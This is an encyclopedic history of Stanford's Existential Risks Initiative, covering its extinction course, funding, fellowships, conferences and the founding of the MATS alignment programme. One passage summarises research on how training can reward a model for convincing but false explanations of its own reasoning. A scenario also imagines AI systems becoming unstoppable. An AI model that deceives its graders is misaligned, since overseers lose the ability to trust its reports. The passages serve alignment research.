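# The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) and the origins of MATS

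## How a Stanford course on human extinction became SERI

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) is a Stanford University programme that supports teaching and research on risks that could end civilisation or the human species. It grew out of a course on human extinction for first-year students. Faculty members Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist, and Paul Edwards, who studies technology and climate science, launched it in May 2020 with students from the campus effective altruism group. SERI later paid for student research, held conferences and started a mentorship programme for AI safety researchers, which is now a separate organisation called MATS.

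An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which civilisation could not recover. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe worldwide harm, whether or not recovery is possible. In The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020), Luby described the worst outcomes short of extinction as ones in which we would "lose all our scientific understanding, all our art", with most survivors illiterate and "no hope of recovery". COVID-19 did harm everywhere but never threatened a collapse of that kind. In practice, the terms are used more loosely. SERI and its funders mostly wrote of "global catastrophic risks", and the student newspaper took the phrase to mean threats to civilisation or the species, which is the narrower idea of existential risk.

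AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and careers do the most good. Its early followers often took well-paid jobs and gave the money to global health charities, but over time many of them came to see preventing extinction as a higher priority. Most of what SERI did in its first years was field-building, which means bringing people, money and institutions into a research field rather than doing the research.

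### The course

Luby grew up in Omaha, Nebraska, near an air command base that he considered an especially likely target for Soviet missiles. He kept thinking about extinction through medical school, and this led him towards infectious disease. In the summer of 2017 he emailed Edwards, whom he had never met, to ask if he would like to teach a course on preventing human extinction. Edwards, who had just taken a job at Stanford but had not yet left Michigan, accepted within half an hour, according to The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020). Edwards had spent thirty years on climate change and before that had worked on the role of computers in nuclear war.

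The two first taught THINK 65, "Preventing Human Extinction", in spring 2019. They expected 40 students and almost 100 came, as Stanford News reported in *Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord* (2020). About 100 students also enrolled the next year, when the pandemic moved the lectures to Zoom.

In Edwards and Luby's syllabus, *Preventing Human Extinction* (2020), the plan for spring 2020 was nineteen fifty-minute lectures and two discussion sections a week. Four threats got two lectures each. Luby took pandemics and artificial intelligence, and Edwards took nuclear war and environmental destruction, although Edwards's first book was about the military origins of AI. The pandemic readings ranged from the influenza of 1918 to a report on Canadian researchers who had rebuilt an extinct poxvirus for $100,000 with mail-order DNA. For nuclear war, students read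 a timeline of accidental close calls and worked through the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both cheat than if they both cooperate. The first AI lecture had readings on autonomous weapons and on China's ambitions in the technology. The second covered superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more capable than people, with chapters from Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*.

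Most of the other eleven lectures dealt with why people think badly about such threats and what might be done anyway. One topic was availability bias, the tendency to give more weight to whatever comes easily to mind. People don't worry much about a nuclear winter, for example, because nobody remembers one. Luby told Stanford News that academic reading does little to correct this, so the instructors also assigned fiction, including David Mitchell's story "The Siphoners". Another recurring idea was "silver buckshot", their name for using many partial measures at once instead of a single silver bullet. One lecture was about whether it would matter if humans went extinct sooner rather than later.

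Sixty per cent of the grade came from a single written project, which each student developed over the term from an annotated bibliography to a final paper. In 2020, one student worked on a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and another on extinction caused by a misaligned AI system.

The course still runs, now as COLLEGE 107 in Stanford's first-year programme in Civic, Liberal and Global Education. Stanford University's *Global Perspectives* page lists Luby as its only instructor, and the Stanford STS Program's *Catastrophic Risks and Solutions (CRS)* page lists it for spring 2027. Edwards has retired from Stanford and become a professor at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, according to the Stanford STS Program's *Alumni Newsletter*. The pool of possible students has grown. From the 2026–27 academic year, first-year students must take COLLEGE courses in all three quarters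 instead of two, and they choose their own course in spring, as The Stanford Daily reported in *University extends COLLEGE to three quarters, defending liberal arts requirements* (2026).

### From course to initiative

In May 2020, Luby gave The Stanford Daily a little vague account of what happened after the first spring. He said the interest had surprised him and Edwards, and then someone from effective altruism, "maybe Kuhan", got in touch, as did Open Philanthropy. Kuhan Jeyapragasan was the president of Stanford Effective Altruism, the student group. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz started, and it already supported work on global catastrophic risks. The newspaper's first version of the story implied that Jeyapragasan had introduced the professors to the funder, but the editors corrected it two days later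 to say that he had not.

In December 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended a first grant of $250,000 to Stanford University for student education about global catastrophic risks. Luby and Edwards planned to spend it on student research and a speaker series. SERI launched on 15 May 2020. Its first project was a summer research programme for undergraduates, which had to start remotely.

The founders tied SERI to several parts of the university and based it at the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), a research centre within Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. Luby and Edwards were both fellows there, and Open Philanthropy had funded the centre before. CISAC mostly gave SERI a standing that a student club could not have had. Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a recommendation to donors, cited the centre's credibility and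 its links to government. It noted that Colin Kahl, a former co-director, had become US Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, and that Condoleezza Rice had begun her career with a CISAC fellowship.

Luby had worked at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and knew one of the four threats at first hand. Because Edwards directed Stanford's undergraduate programme in Science, Technology and Society (STS), the subject gained a place in the curriculum beyond a single course. The programme opened a concentration called Catastrophic Risks and Solutions, which still exists. Its scope is wider than SERI's. Edwards said it would also cover regional disasters, such as a large earthquake in the Bay Area.

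Students did much of the organising. About 20 undergraduates belonged to SERI in June 2020, some from the course and some from Stanford EA. Jeyapragasan wrote in *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* (2021), a post on the movement's online forum, that the student group had "started and run most of the programming" of SERI. SERI's programmes included the summer research, a conference, and reading groups on AI safety, biosecurity and the social sciences.

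From September 2019 Jeyapragasan held a grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports local EA groups, to organise the group for 20 hours a week. He estimated that he spent about 40, while finishing a master's degree. When he took over, the group effectively had one organiser. Its first introductory reading course brought 15 to 20 students together for one catered weekly discussion, and only one of them became more involved afterwards. He then split the course into smaller groups, with two to five students per organiser. Attendance improved, more people did the reading, and each quarter one to three of them became committed organisers, who supplied much of SERI's labour.

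It was also a fragile source, because students graduate. Jeyapragasan warned that several once-successful EA groups, including Stanford's, had nearly died out because they lacked successors. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity within the movement, that he had made a mistake in trying to make the group a "factory of impact". He said he had put so much into large programmes for newcomers that he neglected the members who were already committed.

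Accounts differ on who founded SERI. Stanford EA's website credits Jeyapragasan and the group's members, while Founders Pledge traces the initiative to the professors' collaboration on the course. Jeyapragasan is more careful than his old group, writing in a post that SERI would have been impossible without the faculty directors and Open Philanthropy. The dates best fit his account. The course came before the student group's revival, and the first grant went to the university for the professors' plans, but the programmes also needed people with time to run them.

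### Who paid

Most of SERI's money came from one funder. The second large grant, $1.5 million over two years, dates from January 2021, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. It added student fellowships, career development and faculty support to the purposes of the first. Two other funders in the same circles gave smaller sums. The EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* entry records $125,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) grant list includes $60,000 for general support, paid through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a separate charity.

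| Date | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $250,000 |
| Second half of 2020 (grant round) | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $125,000 |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $1,500,000 over two years |
| May 2021 | EA Funds | $60,000 |
| After January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $630,000 |

The last grant listed was for general support, and Open Philanthropy described it as a follow-up to the January 2021 grant. The five grants total $2,565,000, of which Open Philanthropy provided about 93 per cent. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also contributed, was not quite independent of the field either. In that round, six recommenders advised the fund and two technology entrepreneurs, Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, according to the fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020). Tallinn, a founder of Skype, is a prominent donor to work on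 AI risk.

Founders Pledge reported as a weakness that Edwards, one of the initiative's two directors, had no tenured post at Stanford. Grants and gifts supported his work, so the initiative had to raise money for him. Founders Pledge suggested that $100,000 a year would cover part of his salary, and CISAC sought a similar amount for a postdoctoral fellow who would do research and teach one or two undergraduate courses. SERI later gained postdocs who teach, and its *Courses* page lists classes on AI safety and AI governance alongside the original course.

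Founders Pledge still recommended SERI to donors, but its endorsement deserves somewhat less weight because it relied on Open Philanthropy's background research and had received grants from Open Philanthropy, which it disclosed. It also acknowledged that SERI's impact was uncertain. A student who becomes interested in existential risk at nineteen may do nothing about it for many years, and SERI would be only one of many influences on that career.

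### The charge of donor influence

In July 2023 the *Washington Post* ran a report by Nitasha Tiku on AI safety at American universities, with Stanford as the main example. Its subtitle, quoted in Lizka's *Washington Post article about EA university groups* (2023), began "A billionaire-backed movement is recruiting college students to fight killer AI". The Anchorage Daily News reprinted the full text as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). Tiku argued that wealthy technology donors were drawing elite students towards a speculative danger and away from others. She reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing a pipeline of talent to fight rogue AI. Student leaders could receive up to $80,000 a year, plus money for health insurance and group expenses. The report mentions SERI as one of many recipients of funding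 and as the sponsor of a student AI safety club.

Timnit Gebru, formerly co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, told Tiku that the conversation had been "hijacked". She and other AI ethicists complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as racist mortgage algorithms. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that those harms deserve a strong response too, and that they also come from systems that do not behave as their programmers intended. He said the foundation had chosen the theoretical risks because too few others were giving them attention.

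SERI's two directors gave different answers. Tiku thought Luby seemed persuaded by the arguments about AI, and he said that nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns. Edwards agreed more with the critics. He had expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but found some of them preoccupied with machines wiping out humanity. He said an AI takeover of the computers needed to end humanity was "not happening", because too many humans were in the loop and would be for 20 or 30 years. He also disliked that online forums had taken the place of peer review, in "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". Still, ChatGPT had convinced him that a university should make room for AI safety. Gabriel Mukobi, who helped organise the student club, said he understood why some people found the movement cultish. He had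 found the extinction argument hard to believe at first, but came to accept it as AI systems improved.

This is a weak charge against SERI's beginnings. AI was already one of the four threats the course covered before Open Philanthropy paid for anything, and in 2020 it took up two of the nineteen lectures. The first two large grants were for education about global catastrophic risks in general. Climate change was the most common subject of student proposals for the first summer programme.

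The charge is stronger when applied to the money's influence on students. Open Philanthropy agreed to pay up to $24,000 for copies of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, for people who attended SERI's conference. Jeyapragasan's post recommended that EA groups judge themselves by how many members became highly engaged with the movement and planned their careers around it. This measure gives groups a reason to persuade students, which Jeyapragasan partly conceded to 80,000 Hours when he agreed that students can tell when someone is giving them a sales pitch. The worry has continued since the report. The student magazine 34th Street (2026) described a new cohort of students who had come up through EA-adjacent summer camps and then college clubs, in a movement that now puts more effort into AI extinction risk than into anything else.

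## Funding student research and holding conferences

SERI's first programme, which it still runs, pays students to spend a summer researching existential risk. In 2020, applicants had to find a mentor and write a project proposal. The stipend was $7,500, and Open Philanthropy funded 10 to 20 projects. The Stanford Daily reported that SERI had received "scores" of detailed applications and that accepting them all would take millions of dollars. Those claims are hard to reconcile, since $2 million would have paid for more than 260 stipends, but SERI clearly had far more applicants than places. It offered the rejected applicants part-time projects and a series of talks.

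SERI later wrote a guide for applicants, *Suggestions for Generating a Project Proposal for SERI's Summer Research Program*. Proposals had to be under 500 words and include a research question, a method, an argument that the work would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, and the applicant's main doubts about it. SERI told students to focus on worst cases, so a question about the worst outcomes of solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) was within scope, but one about climate change and health in California was not. In ten weeks, a student could build simple models of how states bargain in a crisis, but could not work out which government policies would best reduce the risk of pandemics. Because a project can be relevant to extinction without helping to prevent it, SERI also asked who would use the findings and how the student would reach those people.

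In 2021 SERI opened the fellowship to applicants worldwide and ran it online. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), then a research centre at Oxford University, was not running its own summer fellowship that year, so its staff helped SERI instead. Open Philanthropy paid for the stipends through BERI. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2021) puts that grant at $210,000, enough for 28 fellows at the 2020 rate.

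Founders Pledge picked out early projects that included a study of the "nuclear hotline", the direct link that lets rival governments talk during a crisis. Another project tried to forecast the speed of "AI takeoff", the period in which AI systems would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. SERI's list of featured projects, *Summer 2021 Undergraduate Research Fellowship*, has nine titles. One fellow modelled a global outbreak of a bird flu that had begun to spread between people. Another worked out balanced diets for a world that had abruptly lost much of its sunlight, as in a nuclear winter. A third project argued that self-enforcing treaties, which each country gains by keeping, reduce the danger of technology races. Three of the nine were clearly about AI, including one on how China makes AI policy. A project on managing "novel ecosystems" seems harder to connect with extinction.

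By 2022 SERI had reversed its application process, so that managers accepted applicants first and then found them mentors. About 325 people applied with short written answers and no project proposal, then interviewed with the manager for their area of risk. The new process helped applicants who did not already know a professor, but it gave SERI less evidence that they could design a project themselves. Thirty-three people took part, 12 in person and 21 remotely. *Enabling Research in X-Risk*, an undated post by an assistant organiser from Trinity College Dublin, appears to describe the same summer. The organisers fitted out an office in Berkeley, ran online events for fellows in the United States and Europe, and flew the remote fellows in for a three-day retreat. Open Philanthropy gave BERI a further $400,000 for the fellowship, as Good Ventures recorded.

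The programme has since returned to campus. For 2025, SERI's *SERI Summer Fellowship* notice limited it to Stanford students and offered weekly advice from a faculty member, postdoctoral scholar or industry expert, along with talks, discussion groups and social events. The 2026 terms required more presence on campus, with fellows working full time at Stanford and attending weekly seminars. Fellows also had to finish with a poster and a presentation. They received space in Encina Hall and a stipend of $8,000, less than 7 per cent more than six years earlier. CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship* notice shows 164 active applications, so demand continued after the programme returned to a single university.

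### Cambridge and Switzerland

Two similar initiatives soon appeared in Europe, the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) and the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI). In 2022, SERI, CERI and CHERI all ran paid summer fellowships with mentors.

| Programme, summer 2022 | Length | Applications | Fellows | Stipend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERI | 10 weeks | about 325 | 33 | $7,500 |
| CERI | 10 weeks | about 650 | 24 | £5,600 |
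| CHERI | 8 weeks | about 80 | 21 | CHF 6,000 |

The names suggest copying, and the Swiss mission statement makes it hard to doubt. SERI launched with the aim to "foster engagement from students and professors to produce meaningful work". The EA Forum's entry on the *Swiss Existential Risk Initiative* quotes the Swiss aim as to "foster engagement from students, researchers and professors to produce meaningful work". The evidence for copying is weaker for the fellowship format, because FHI already had a summer research fellowship that any of the three could have borrowed from.

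Both European programmes have dropped the SERI-style name. CERI's fellowship became the ERA Fellowship, according to *Announcing the ERA Cambridge Summer Research Fellowship*. CHERI is now Pivotal Research, and Open Philanthropy gave its summer fellowship two grants totalling $286,500.

### Reading groups and courses

During term, SERI ran discussion groups, which cost less than fellowships and accepted students who were not ready to do research. The four groups in 2021 covered AI safety, biosecurity, the social sciences and Ord's *The Precipice*. SERI ran the biosecurity group jointly with Cambridge University.

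SERI also wanted more courses for credit. Founders Pledge reported that SERI hoped to develop classes on unaligned AI and on threats from synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms). The AI classes now exist. SERI hoped to expand its seed grants for doctoral students, postdocs and faculty as well.

### The conferences

The first Stanford Existential Risks Conference took place on 17 and 18 April 2021. Its speakers included Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO who had negotiated the New START nuclear treaty with Russia. Founders Pledge took the speaker list as evidence that SERI could bring important people together. In *What Questions Should We Ask Speakers at the Stanford Existential Risks Conference?* (2021), Jeyapragasan, who posts as kuhanj, asked EA Forum readers for questions to put to the speakers being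 interviewed. These included Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn, Habiba Islam of 80,000 Hours, and Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Cotra and Tallinn both had ties to SERI's funders.

The second conference, in February 2022, has left little trace. The Swiss organisers used it to advertise their fellowship.

The third conference, from 20 to 22 April 2023, was more academic. It was free, people could attend in person or online, and more than 40 speakers joined the five keynote speakers. It focused on how one risk can strengthen or weaken another. It also included discussions of the ethics of "radical longtermism", according to SERI's *Stanford Existential Risks Conference, April 20-22, 2023*. Longtermism, which many effective altruists support, is the view that improving the distant future is among the most important things people can do now.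 The keynote speakers included Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and Daniel Deudney, a political scientist who has written against space expansion.

Zimmer, Undheim and Edwards edited the proceedings, *Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades* (2023), and wanted them to draw on a wider range of disciplines than the field had so far. Futuribles' *A review of global existential risks* lists 19 papers on subjects from disinformation to aesthetics, only two of which have AI in their titles. Émile Torres, a prominent critic of longtermism, wrote about people who would destroy the world if they had the means.

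Florian Ulrich Jehn's paper illustrates the conference's theme. In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail, so survivors depend on whatever ecosystems can still supply. Jehn considered this scenario together with planetary boundaries, proposed limits on how far people can safely disturb the Earth's systems. If people had already exceeded those limits, survivors would have less to fall back on. Researchers who study nuclear war and environmental decline separately would therefore underestimate the danger of both.

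R. Daniel Bressler and Jeff Alstott proposed an intergovernmental panel on global catastrophic risks, much like the one that assesses climate science for governments. Such a panel could give governments better knowledge, but it would not fix the political problems raised in the volume's closing paper. In that paper, *The Emergence of a Cascading X-Risks Paradigm Steeped in Transdisciplinarity*, Undheim (2023) suggested that ordinary political debate may lack the tools to deal with combined risks, and that governing them could prove harder than understanding the technologies behind them.

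SERI held another conference in 2024 and published the proceedings. Since then it has held one-day symposia, with speakers mostly from the San Francisco Bay Area. The first, on 4 April 2025, offered 180 places and a live stream, according to the announcement *Register for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium*. It was about the risks that arise when global problems interact with the policies meant to reduce them.

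The symposium on 3 April 2026 was about emerging technologies, and in-person registration filled up. Russell gave the opening talk and Gottemoeller joined a panel on weapons of mass destruction. Both had spoken at the first conference five years earlier. CISAC's programme, *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026*, lists eight sessions between the opening and closing remarks. Two were explicitly about AI, one on geopolitics and the other on AI's effects on society. Even if Russell's talk is counted as a third, AI took up less than half the time (120 of 315 minutes). Two sessions covered defence against biological threats, and the others covered weapons, energy and the environment, and public opinion.

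A larger share of the research is about AI. Luby Lab's *Existential Risks* page, which lists selected publications by Luby's group and SERI researchers, has 11 entries for 2024. Six have AI or language models in their titles. One examines whether language models would escalate conflicts if they advised military commanders and diplomats, and another compares the threat from AI to nuclear winter. None of the three entries for 2025 is about AI.

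### The Cascading Risk Study

Interacting risks were also the subject of SERI's largest research project of its own. Trond Arne Undheim, a research fellow, ran the Cascading Risk Study, and Luby was its principal investigator. Undheim began with five stories about how the world might be close to extinction by 2075:

- Thirty years of rapid growth end in a disaster involving a new energy technology.
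- Climate change and the loss of species leave the Earth without clean water and short of food, with a fifth of its 2025 population.
- A regional war that begins in 2055 brings on nuclear winter and financial collapse.
- AI systems change abruptly around 2050 and become unstoppable with the help of the social groups that paid for them.
- Synthetic compounds escape from laboratories in 2047 and 2067 and poison the water supply.

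SERI then ran a survey about these futures, inviting scientists, futurists, activists, executives and students, among others, to take part through its *Stanford Cascading Risk Study* page. Volunteers could also join a three-hour focus group and play a board game designed for the study. Undheim (2023), in *Scenarios 2075*, reported on 145 respondents, whom he called an expert sample. They did not think 2075, the date the scenarios were built around, was relevant for human extinction, but they were strongly concerned about 2225 and beyond. Biotechnology and AI worried them most, especially in combination. Since people chose to take part and the invitation was so broad, this is weak evidence of what specialists believe.

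In *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks in AI, climate, synthetic bio*, Undheim and Ahmad (2024) then quantified the stories. They chose 19 indicators, such as GDP and trade, each with at least a decade of data, and extended the trends to 2075. They grouped the indicators into indices for six areas, including technology, health and governance. In most of the single-disaster scenarios, a catastrophe slowed growth without reversing it. A "high" impact changed the annual growth rate by 50 per cent, so growth of 3 per cent a year would fall to 1.5 per cent. They based the duration of the damage on the Great Depression, so it lasted about a decade and was worst in the first five to seven years.

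For combined disasters, Undheim and Ahmad changed their assumptions so that growth rates turned negative and the indices hardly recovered before 2075. In a "monster" scenario, where everything went wrong, they multiplied the damage by up to 1.3. They found that the world would recover from a single catastrophe within 25 years, but several close together around mid-century could lead to a depression with no visible end.

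Much of that result follows from the method, because the model allowed for recovery after one disaster but almost ruled it out after several. The number of disasters needed also depends on the assumptions. It is five to seven if two disasters do twice the damage of one, and three to five if they make each other modestly worse, but the figure in the paper's conclusion is two or more.

Economic output is also a poor measure of extinction. In the runaway AI scenario, people lose control of their main institutions, yet GDP climbs steeply. Undheim and Ahmad acknowledged that they had modelled only economic effects, not deaths, and that even the monster scenario did not reach extinction. The study is more useful for thinking about combinations of risks than for forecasting them.

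### Did the fellowships change anyone?

Founders Pledge expected the results of SERI's work with students to be slow, spread out and hard to measure. SERI has published no figures on what its former fellows went on to do. The best evidence is a 2022 survey in which SERI, CERI and CHERI asked their fellows the same questions at the start, middle and end of the summer.

The organisers asked fellows how likely they were to spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. Their answers averaged about 80 per cent at the start and did not measurably rise. On average, fellows also felt no more comfortable about taking on a long research project at the end than at the start, as most gained a little confidence but a few lost a lot. Yet they named learning to do research as one of the main benefits, and rated their progress at 5.7 on a ten-point scale where 5 meant an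 ordinary academic internship.

Fellows also valued the people they met. Those who spent at least part of the summer together left with about ten people they would feel comfortable asking for career help, compared with four for fully remote fellows. This supports SERI's later decision to require fellows to be on campus, although SERI did this by closing the programme to everyone outside Stanford.

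The survey has serious gaps. Of the 78 fellows in the three programmes, 50 completed the final questionnaire, and the organisers could match only 25 of those with answers from the start. All the answers were the fellows' own judgements, and nobody surveyed the applicants who did not get a place. When asked what they would have done without a place, fellows most often mentioned an internship in another field, studying or doing research on their own, or nothing related to a career. That suggests the money changed how some of them spent the summer, but it is weak evidence of any effect over the following ten years.

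The flat result may also reflect whom the programmes chose. Someone who already puts their chance of a career in the field at 80 per cent can't raise that estimate much. A similar fellowship at the University of Chicago, where about two-thirds of the fellows were new to the subject, reported a dramatic rise in how important fellows thought the subject was. Newcomers can change their minds more, but they may also be less likely to stay. SERI could learn more by tracing its 2022 applicants and comparing the 33 who got in with those who narrowly missed out.

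## Starting a mentorship programme for alignment researchers

In late 2021 SERI started a programme solely for AI alignment, called ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars, or MATS. At the time, people who wanted to learn about alignment could take AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online reading course that began in Cambridge and is now run by BlueDot Impact, but they had no obvious route into research afterwards. SERI's organisers thought many of them had enough talent but lacked contacts, colleagues, savings or a willingness to take risks.

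By the course's own estimates, about 18 of the 342 people who took it in 2022 already worked on AI safety when they enrolled, and 123 worked on it roughly full-time two years later. Some of those 123 may have gone through MATS or a similar programme.

When a reader asked what "alignment theory" meant, one of the organisers said they had no concrete definition. Roughly, it meant work that would "reason about alignment from first principles" instead of running experiments. The programme's only mentor at first was Evan Hubinger, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. In practice he decided what counted as alignment theory, because the scholars worked from his reading list and his list of open problems.

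### The trial

SERI asked the discussion leaders of the Cambridge course to name promising participants, and then interviewed the people they named. It paid those it selected to do a six-week trial at 10 hours a week. They read Hubinger's list, and each wrote a distillation, a piece that explains and extends an existing research text. Hubinger picked the texts, mostly posts from an online forum for alignment research, and the participants signed up for the ones that interested them. He then judged the results and decided who would go on to two months of research.

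SERI planned to publish 10 to 15 distillations between 7 and 17 December 2021. Ryan Kidd, a participant who now runs MATS, told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that the pilot ended up with five people. Each participant wrote one post, so probably 10 to 15 people wrote distillations and five of them, between a third and a half, went on to do research. Open Philanthropy supported this first cohort with three grants to BERI totalling $195,000. That is $39,000 for each of the five, but the grants may also have paid for the distillation trial, and SERI provided housing and an office.

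One of the posts was about "inaccessible information", the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's term for information an AI model has that outsiders can't reliably get from it. For example, a model that predicts what Alice will say next may contain detailed information about her thoughts. Its developers can check the predictions against what she says, but not whether the information about her thoughts is accurate. They could train the model to explain itself, but if graders can't distinguish true explanations from convincing ones, it may learn to give convincing explanations whether or not they are true.

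In the post's example, a model predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream today because it has learned that he refuses it every third day. "Bob refuses ice cream when it's cold, and today is cold" sounds more plausible, so a grader may reward that false explanation. Honesty can also be more complicated to learn, because an honest model has to translate its internal workings into human terms, while a model that aims only to convince can skip that step. If training favours simple solutions, it may therefore favour a dishonest model.

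The writer then extended Christiano's idea to a new MIRI project, which was collecting human-written explanations to train an AI that runs a text adventure game. They argued that the AI's explanations would not necessarily be true, since it could learn to write whatever readers found believable.

A distillation let Hubinger see, in only about 60 hours, how well someone understood a difficult text and whether they could add to it, and it gave other people a useful explanation. It was a weaker test of whether they could find a good research question, because he had chosen the texts. Researchers also responded to some of the posts about their work. One post covered John Wentworth's hypothesis that very different minds, including AI systems, tend to arrive at the same basic concepts. Wentworth commented that the writer had slightly misread him. He had meant that AI systems would probably learn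 the things people care about, which is a weaker claim than that they would learn human values. Wentworth was a MATS mentor six months later.

### Who ran it

Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop organised the pilot. Kidd had a PhD in physics from the University of Queensland, where he had also run the effective altruism group for several years. During the pilot he visited the organisers in Berkeley and gave them a list of recommendations based on that experience, and they invited him to help run the next round. Zhang soon left to found the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, with the researcher Dan Hendrycks. Warlop stayed a while longer. Christian Smith, who had studied particle physics and teaching at Stanford, joined as Kidd's co-director.

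Kidd, Warlop and Zhang signed the announcement for summer 2022, and by October Smith had replaced Zhang on the team.

Accounts differ on who the co-founders were. Kidd told Haimes that Zhang was "the other co-founder", apparently along with Warlop. MATS's staff page lists Kidd and Smith as co-founders, while Kidd's older EA Forum profile lists him only as co-director since 2022. The two versions are compatible if Zhang and Warlop founded the programme at SERI, and Kidd and Smith founded the separate organisation it later became. None of these accounts lists Hubinger as a founder, although he chose the texts, the problems and the first scholars.

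### Summer 2022

Kidd, Warlop and Zhang announced the second round on 27 April 2022, in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*. There were now six mentors: Hubinger, Wentworth, Alex Gray, Beth Barnes, Leo Gao and Stuart Armstrong. Applications were open to anyone, but for less than three weeks. Selection questions set by each mentor replaced the distillation, and people who applied to several mentors had to answer each set. The organisers wanted applicants who knew as much as a graduate of the reading course, had done technical research and strongly wanted a career in alignment.

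| Stage | Dates | Work | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 6 June to 1 July | Online reading and group discussion, about 10 hours a week | $6,000 for the reading and the sprint |
| Research sprint | 4 to 15 July | Two weeks with a mentor, to test whether they suited each other | |
| Research | 25 July to 16 September | Eight weeks in Berkeley | $16,000 |

SERI also paid for housing, office space and events with other alignment researchers. During the research stage, MATS scholars earned $2,000 a week, compared with $750 in SERI's own summer fellowship.

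Kidd remembers 30 participants, while MATS's *Summer 2022* page lists 31, with seven mentors. By either count, the programme had grown about sixfold in half a year. The page also describes five weeks online instead of the planned six.

Open Philanthropy made three grants for this cohort, totalling $1,008,127. If 30 scholars each received the full $22,000, stipends came to $660,000, about two-thirds of the total. That would leave about $348,000, or $11,600 per scholar, for housing, offices, travel and staff. This rough estimate assumes that all 30 finished and that no other funder paid. The second assumption is uncertain because the Long-Term Future Fund, another effective altruism grantmaker, paid the stipends for the next cohort. Kidd said that MATS never took money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable fund was supporting many similar projects that summer.

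### The reasoning, and how well it held up

The announcement set out why the organisers had designed the programme this way. Most of their reasons were claims that later cohorts could test.

They believed that nobody yet knew which approach to alignment would work, so MATS should support many of them and "decorrelate failure". If one line of research failed, others might still succeed. Kidd still thinks this way, and compared MATS to an index fund in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast. The policy is sensible for people who can't tell which approach is best, but having several mentors only helps if their ideas can fail separately, and six people from the same small community may share the same mistaken assumptions. An index fund also invests most in whatever is already large, so a programme that works like one does little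 for ideas that the field has overlooked. Kidd told Haimes that MATS has tried to correct this by giving extra places to less popular research.

The organisers also thought that working one-to-one with a mentor was the best and quickest way to learn research, and that scholars could repay mentors by acting as research assistants. Johannes Treutlein, for example, worked with Hubinger in summer 2022 and co-authored his paper on the risks of AI models that make predictions, according to MATS's *Johannes Treutlein* profile. He went on to a PhD and then to the AI company Anthropic. But MATS chose which alumni to profile, and later surveys were more mixed. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, fewer than half of scholars (38 per cent) named mentorship as the most valuable part of the programme. The benefits that mentors mentioned most were helping new researchers, gaining experience as a mentor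 and advancing AI safety, and did not include help with their own research.

The organisers considered mentors' time the scarcest resource, so they let mentors shape the programme and leave whenever they wanted. A mentor's departure was a risk for any scholar who had moved to Berkeley to work with one person. In *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* (2022), Kidd, Warlop and Smith promised each scholar in the next cohort only an hour or two of a mentor's time each week. At that rate, a mentor with four scholars, about the average in summer 2022, would still spend four to eight hours a week on meetings.

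Willing mentors were less scarce than the organisers had feared. The next cohort had 17 mentors. For the winter 2024–25 cohort, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 scholars, while MATS had 80 places. Kidd still calls mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety, which makes sense only if he means mentors good enough for MATS to accept, or mentors across the whole field.

The organisers thought mentors' time was so scarce that they preferred rejecting a strong applicant to admitting a weak one, who would use up hours that a better scholar could have had. Kidd later wrote on the EA Forum that MATS accepted about 15 per cent of applicants, and that many of those it rejected were very capable researchers or engineers with no better option. The strict selection was also not very accurate. After the fourth cohort, *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* still listed better filtering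 of applicants first among its planned changes.

This strictness fits poorly with the original justification for MATS, which was that ordinary obstacles, such as a lack of money or contacts, held back many potential researchers. A programme built on that idea would look for talented people who faced those obstacles. Kidd told Haimes that MATS chooses the people it can turn into research leaders fastest, rather than those whose careers it would change most. By 2023 the typical scholar was already a master's or doctoral student in a technical subject.

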